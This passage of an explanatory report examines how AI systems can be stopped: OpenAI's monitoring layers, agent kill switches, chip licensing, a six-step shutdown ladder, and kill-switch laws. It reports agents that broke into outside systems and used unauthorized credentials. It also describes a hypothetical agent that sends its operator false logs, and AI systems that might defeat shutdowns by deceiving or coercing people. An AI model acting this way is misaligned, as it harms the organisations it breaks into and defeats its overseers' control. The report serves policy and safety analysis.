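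A central list of jobs could still make an ordinary stop much more complete, because it should help staff find every job that uses a given model, including a checkpoint like the one OpenAI missed in July.

Outsiders should test whether Control Room works under pressure. A week after announcing it, OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, were beginning independent assessments of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. An unannounced drill, in which assessors trigger an alert and time how long the job keeps running, would be better evidence than the company's stated maximum delay. It would also have been an easy way to discover before September 20 that the automatic stop didn't work.

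### What the monitors depend on

Stopping a job in 35 seconds is useful only if somebody or something has decided to stop it. OpenAI's monitoring has several layers. Detectors that inspect the model's internal activity run on every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to another AI model for review. More thorough automated investigators then examine the reasoning, the actions and the whole sequence of events, followed by human reviewers. The company can afford to run the simple detectors everywhere because the expensive investigators run only on what the detectors pass on.

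The detectors also make the system less dependent on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing reports that changes at the company had made GPT-6 Astra "even less auditable" than earlier models. OpenAI had acknowledged a similar problem in Astra's system card. A detector can still raise an alert when the written reasoning reveals little, but the people who have 30 minutes to decide whether the alert is false will find that harder.

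Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. According to Axios, the company's report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 describes automated systems that monitor for sabotage and other misbehavior and can flag suspicious behavior, delay risky actions and alert people. Axios found that Anthropic was focusing more on testing whether its monitors could detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown.

Delaying one action is a smaller step than ending a run. It causes little disruption if the alarm is false, and it can prevent harm before anyone has time to investigate. Anthropic also found this kind of monitor more reliable in its tests after the Mythos 5 incident. But an agent whose action is delayed can still try another, so people would need a way to stop the whole run if the attempts continued.

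AI control research looks for safeguards that hold even if the model is uncooperative. Tests have found gaps in monitoring, and an operator learns more from such tests than from a monitor that has never raised an alarm. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a METR researcher look for these gaps and for fixing some of the problems.

### Cutting off an agent's access

Many businesses run agents on someone else's model. They can't turn off the model, but they can take away the agent's access to their own systems. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work.

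The company promises that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." The idea is sound, because the block takes effect in the systems the agent tries to use rather than in the agent itself. But it can cover only access that the product manages, and the same model will keep running for other customers. The promise is also the seller's own description, so a buyer would want to see the switch used against an agent that was trying to keep working.

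Having four sizes of stop lets staff act on a suspicion by stopping one session, then widen the stop later. Staff who can only stop everything at once will hesitate, particularly if the evidence is unclear, and may wait too long.

### Chips that need a license

None of these software designs can stop a stolen copy, because the thief doesn't have to run the developer's software. Controls on chips might, since a thief needs chips too. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorization. Axios explains that under this system of operating licenses, an AI system would lose its computing power if the chips it depended on had no authorization.

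The main advantage of expiring chip licenses is that nobody has to deliver a stop order, which would have to reach every copy of the system, including copies whose location is unknown. The licensing authority can instead decline to renew a license, and the chip stops when the license expires. With a 30-day license, a system could run for up to 30 days after the decision. A one-day license would shorten the wait to a day at most, but every chip would need a new license daily, and a failure at the licensing authority could stop legitimate work within hours.

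A license would authorize a chip to run, whatever model was on it. To stop a stolen model, the authority would first have to learn which chips were running it. If it knew only that the stolen copy was somewhere in a large data center, it would have to choose between cutting off many innocent users and leaving the copy running.

Versions of the technology already exist, according to Axios, but the think tank believes that today's systems would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A license check built into hardware is harder for an AI system to reach than a switch in ordinary software. But the chip's owner can reach it, and if the weights were stolen, the owner may be the thief or an accomplice. Thiergart and colleagues noted that commercial AI chips lack protection against physical attacks. This is a serious weakness for licensing, which has to work in buildings that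 the licensing authority doesn't control.

Chip licensing also raises political objections. An authority that can turn off a dangerous system can turn off any other system that uses the same chips, and a government might be tempted to use this power against a rival country, a critic or a competitor of a favored company. Foreign buyers would have good reason to prefer chips that don't need a license. Short licenses would increase the authority's power by letting it act faster. Requiring several independent parties to agree before withdrawing a license would make abuse harder, but it would also slow an emergency stop.

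Licensing would create a single point of failure as well. Attackers who broke into the licensing authority could disrupt computing everywhere or issue licenses to themselves. OpenAI accepts a comparable risk with Control Room, but a fault there would halt only OpenAI's research. A fault in a worldwide licensing system could disable computers in hospitals and banks, along with those needed to repair the fault.

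Even with political agreement, licensed chips would take years to matter. Chipmakers would have to design and test the new features, and customers would keep using the chips they already owned. The think tank says the countries with access to these chips would need to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips include the mechanism. Otherwise, buyers could avoid it by shopping elsewhere. In September 2026, Axios still described the design as a proposal, so nobody has tried to stop an AI system this way on a large scale. Chip licensing is the only design here that could in principle stop a stolen copy, but it can't help with any models stolen in the next few years.

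### The cost of false alarms

A rule that requires staff to stop an agent unless they can show it is safe will sometimes stop harmless work, and how often depends on how rare real misconduct is. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents in a week and 10 of them do something dangerous. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one harmless agent in a thousand would raise about 109 alerts, about 100 of them false. If staff could conclusively clear 80 of the false alerts within half an hour, they would pause 20 harmless agents along with the 9 dangerous ones.

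Eleven false alerts for every real one are acceptable if a pause loses only a few hours of work. The greater danger is that people who see so many false alerts will start to clear them without looking closely. OpenAI's requirement that they reach a conclusive answer should help, but it will be hard to follow in the middle of the night after ten false alerts in a row.

Rocket Lab lost the rocket on Electron's first flight because of a false alarm. A mistaken stop does less damage in AI training, because the developer can usually restart a paused run from a checkpoint. The developer can therefore justify stopping on weaker evidence than flight testers would want before destroying a vehicle.

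Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates the amount at roughly 20 percent of the computing used to run the monitored models, although this varies widely between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing monitoring uses overall. The monitoring requirement covers training and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it covers all use of Astra with tools.

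Stopping work on one model frees expensive computers for other work. When OpenAI found early evidence in August that Astra might be dangerously capable at cyberattacks, it restricted the model to more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2 percent. A pause can still delay an important model, but the company does not have to leave its chips idle, which should make the decision easier. Stopping one model may also speed up work on others.

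### Stopping a system that others rely on

A shutdown does much more harm once people outside the company depend on the system. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for it. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), rejects the bipartisan effort in Congress to require kill switches and predicts in its title that a switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

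That prediction does not hold for every kind of stop. Pausing an evaluation inside a company harms nobody outside it, and blocking one customer's agent affects only that customer. But a developer that suddenly withdrew a widely used model could interrupt work in thousands of organizations, some of which no longer have staff who know how to do the job by hand. People with the authority to stop the model would know this, and might delay for the same reason that Chinese officials left a working termination system unused in 1996. If customers keep an older model or a manual procedure ready, a stop does less harm, so the developer can more easily order one in time.

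The same dependence on the system makes a kill switch hard to test. OpenAI can run a drill on its research computers and lose some work, but a full test on a public product would cut off paying users. Developers could test one data center or one group of volunteers at a time, but a switch that works on each part separately may still fail to stop every copy when used on everything at once.

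## Legal and physical power to compel a stop

A developer can usually stop an AI system that runs on its own computers. But it may not want to, because it could lose customers or be sued, and it may be unable to if another company runs the system. Someone else would then have to order the stop and enforce it. President Trump has suggested that this will be easy. "We'll have a little gear. Boom," he said of stopping robots, according to Axios. In June 2026, US officials used export controls to force an AI company to withdraw its models, the clearest case of a government doing so.

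### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models

On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license to export the models or provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The firm calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

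Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The order covered only people who were not US nationals, but Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were US nationals. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials feared misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. The government first let Anthropic release the models to selected partners, then lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

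The case shows that a government can make a cooperative company withdraw a model within a day, even without a law written for the purpose. It is much weaker evidence about stopping a system that might resist, because neither model had done anything to prompt the order and nobody had to search for hidden copies. Anthropic also kept the weights, which is why it could restore access so quickly.

Export controls would also work poorly for many other stops. They restrict who may receive a model, so a company that used one only within the US, with American staff, could presumably have kept running it. They would therefore miss much of the risk from rogue deployments, which could begin inside a developer's own offices.

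The government has not published the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping that review saves time, which matters in an emergency, but it also makes it easier for one department to withdraw a model by mistake or for political reasons. A withdrawal can also affect people far beyond the company. The order cut off users in the UK without warning, according to an explainer from NEPIC, a British industry group.

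### Six ways to stop a system

Political scientists at Brown University and two other universities have studied what US authorities could do without the developer's cooperation. Their October white paper, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI system's electricity fast enough.

In one example, a mid-sized company builds an agent on a licensed model and runs the agent in a rented part of a data center. It breaks into hundreds of organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the company false logs, and the model's developer cannot turn the agent off.

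Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the activity | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
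| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and getting a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data center's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
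| 6. Disconnect the facility from the electrical grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers outside the US |

Evidence already suggests problems with the first two steps. Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. OpenAI's agents did so in July. The company's Control Room strengthens the third step for research on its own computers, but it would not help with the agent in the white paper's example, which runs on someone else's computers.

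Cutting the power is relevant only when the earlier steps have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons they might fail: the developer refuses to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI system could cause any of these by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people involved.

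If each of the ladder's first five steps failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 emergencies. But an AI system that was trying to stay on would try to defeat all the steps at once, so the failures would not be independent and all five could fail together far more often. Independence is much harder to achieve here than in a flight termination system, because the AI system can influence everyone who has to carry out the steps.

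No public incident has involved an AI system that deliberately disabled all these responses. A more ordinary danger is that people fail to recognize the emergency, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27, which can happen without any scheming by the system. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the industry's safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, a government would have to argue about whether there was an emergency while the agent kept running.

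### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail. One is that officials may not know where to send it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could be in any of many smaller, less visible facilities. Even if investigators found the agent's data center, they would still be unsure which authority could order the cutoff and on what legal basis.

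The other main obstacle is that data centers have their own generators to keep them running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in northern Virginia, in July 2024 and February 2025, in which data centers stayed on after losing their grid connection.

In the first incident, 60 data centers suddenly dropped off the grid and switched to on-site generators, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025). A standard safety mechanism for protecting computer equipment triggered the switch. Carrier Management (2025), which carried the same Reuters investigation, traced the fault to a failed surge protector on a power line near Fairfax. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) reports that about 40 data centers did the same in February 2025, after another power line fault. Together, these data centers used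 as much power as more than a million homes.

These data centers left the grid automatically, and nobody was trying to shut them down. But the incidents are good evidence that losing grid power doesn't stop a well-equipped data center. Disconnecting so many large users at once also endangers everyone else on the grid, because power plants suddenly produce more electricity than it needs. Quartz (2026) reports that in the Fairfax case, the grid operator and the local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts. Officials who weren't sure which building housed an agent might disconnect a whole district, but that could cause a blackout while the agent kept running on a generator.

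Existing emergency powers over electricity are meant to preserve supply, not to shut down AI systems. During heat waves in 2026, the US Energy Department let grid operators tell large users, including data centers, to switch to their own generators so that more electricity was left for others (Spotlight PA, 2026). The same order would not stop a dangerous AI system, because it would tell the data center to change its power source and keep running.

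Some new data centers won't depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 planned projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Many may be delayed or never built. New Mexico's top land official, for example, rejected a gas pipeline for one 2.5-gigawatt project. But if such a data center is built, a utility won't be able to shut it down by cutting off grid power.

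Generators eventually need more fuel, so a power cut might still work if officials could wait for it to run out. Colgan and colleagues call this at best a weak backstop, and think the realistic way to compel an unwilling company is through the courts. A judge could order the data center's operator to shut down the right machines, which would be more precise than disconnecting the building. But getting the order would take time, during which the agent could extend its access or move.

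Colgan and colleagues' conclusion covers only US authority over facilities that run American frontier models, not international coordination or controls built into the model. It assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They think a shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order. They also acknowledge that authorities might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization.

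A power cut is therefore most useful in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the system stays in one identifiable place and is too dangerous for officials to wait for a court, but not so dangerous that they would ignore the law. These cases still matter because they include the sort of criminal or commercial system that seems more likely than a civilizational threat. A new law could also make the most difference in these cases, by settling in advance who may give the order to cut power and who has to obey it.

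Cutting power at one site would do little to stop an AI system that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines more drastic measures, including a global internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. These would also damage the communications and equipment that people need in an emergency, so they are a poor substitute for stopping the system earlier.

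### Laws that require an ability to stop

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut down their models, but it did not become law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computing power. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown," which meant halting the training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down in advance the conditions for doing so.

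Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The shutdown duty was fairly modest. It applied only to copies the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to recall stolen or openly released weights. But it might have made companies keep a reliable list of their own copies, which would have helped OpenAI in July 2026.

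The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, regulates systems largely by their use, the approach Newsom favored. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them, for example with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

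Article 14 of the EU AI Act suits a machine with an operator sitting beside it. Its requirement that the system halt safely is also useful for agents that change live systems. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, which may not include an agent doing research inside an AI company, and it does not cover copies the operator doesn't know about.

The act gives the Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and most agents. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. This is closer to what the US did in June, but has the advantage of being openly stated in law. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop it from running in the US or China.

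At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This sets a stop condition in advance, but each company chooses its own thresholds and no government can enforce the promise. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause shows how much such promises depend on what competitors do.

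### Laws that require a report

Later state laws focus on reporting problems to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut down their models.

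The thresholds for reporting are high. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and METR found only rare, weak signs that the agents meant to deceive people. A developer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report such a breach, even though the warning could help officials prepare for a worse one.

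Even a prompt report comes too late to help with most stops, because an agent with stolen credentials can do a great deal in 72 hours. The reports would be more useful afterward, when regulators could use them to learn which stops had failed and require better ones.

### Bills before Congress

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a duty to be able to stop a model and a power to order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

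The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Regulators would also have to consider smaller steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an older version. These options would help because people hesitate to stop a system others rely on.

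If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, the bill would let the secretary order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The process would then run as follows:

1. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, and tells users as far as it can.
2. It confirms to the government that it has complied, and officials verify this through audits, inspections or technical data.
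3. It may ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer.
4. It may also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

It is right to stop first and argue later in an emergency, much as flight testers do when someone calls an abort. The requirement to verify the shutdown is also valuable, since a company may wrongly believe it has stopped every copy. But the bill sets no conditions for restarting the model, whereas the Air Force treats restarting as a separate decision.

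A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year. A company earning more than this from a model could lose more by obeying than by paying the fines. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that would bring back the delay the bill is meant to avoid.

The bill's definitions leave larger gaps. It counts sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding from a monitor, or gaining unauthorized access to weights as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, which suits shutdown resistance much better than a rule that requires injuries. However, it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." The July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all arose from structured tests, so the secretary might have had no power to order a stop even after agents had broken into real companies. The exclusion makes sense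 while a test's effects stay inside the test, but the bill would be stronger if the exclusion ended once those effects reached outside systems.

The bill also might not cover the agent in the white paper by Colgan and colleagues. The secretary could send an order only to a company that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and the mid-sized company running that agent probably wouldn't qualify. The original developer might, but it had no control over the agent. Homeland Security could widen the definition by rule, but it would have to do so before the emergency. The bill gives the secretary no explicit power over data center operators or electric utilities, which control the last steps of the ladder.

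At the start of December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three other major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
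- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The best time to stop a model is often before its release, because the developer still holds the only authorized copies. But blocking a release does not stop an agent that escapes during training or internal use. Evaluators inside the company might notice such an agent sooner, and they would be well placed to check whether staff could stop it.

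Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who should decide to stop a system and too little on how to carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this criticism by requiring companies to maintain a working shutdown mechanism, but only for systems they operate themselves. None of the four proposals is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

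### Britain's debate over a kill switch

Alex Sobel, a British Labour member of Parliament, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the campaign group ControlAI. The amendment, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, could give the government "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system inside one, in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the proposal is aimed at catastrophic risks to people's lives, essential services or national security.

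Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Supporters can favour these powers without believing that such an emergency is likely, because a government that waited for one before seeking them would have to pass a law, or persuade a judge, while the damage was under way.

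The government rejected the idea on September 11, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in the UK would not prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes both the BBC's report and Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, who argued that switching off access would do little to protect the British from superintelligent systems built in the US.

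Both are right about models that run abroad. A British minister can't shut down a data center in Virginia, and cutting British users off from a model would not stop it from attacking British computers. This is a serious limit because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

Despite this objection, the amendment would still be useful for ordering a shutdown inside Britain. If a dangerous agent were running in a British data center, ministers could use the amendment to make the operator stop it, whoever had developed the model. This power corresponds to the fourth step on the Brown ladder, where American authorities would probably need a court order. Backup power wouldn't be a problem, because the operator can turn off the computers directly. Ministers would still have to find the right data center, and an agent with copies in other countries would survive.

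A power this broad is also risky because data centers run hospital records, banking and communications as well as AI, so a mistaken order could do serious damage. The amendment reduces this risk by letting ministers target one AI system instead of a whole building. That would work only if the operator could identify the system and separate it from everything else, which the government could test in drills.

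On October 19 the government tabled its own amendment to the same bill, seeking different powers over AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the amendment would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalize those that don't comply.

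Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and that such rules could delay access to them. She cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US. The government could still learn from inspections whether a company is able to carry out a shutdown order, which it would need to know before relying on one.
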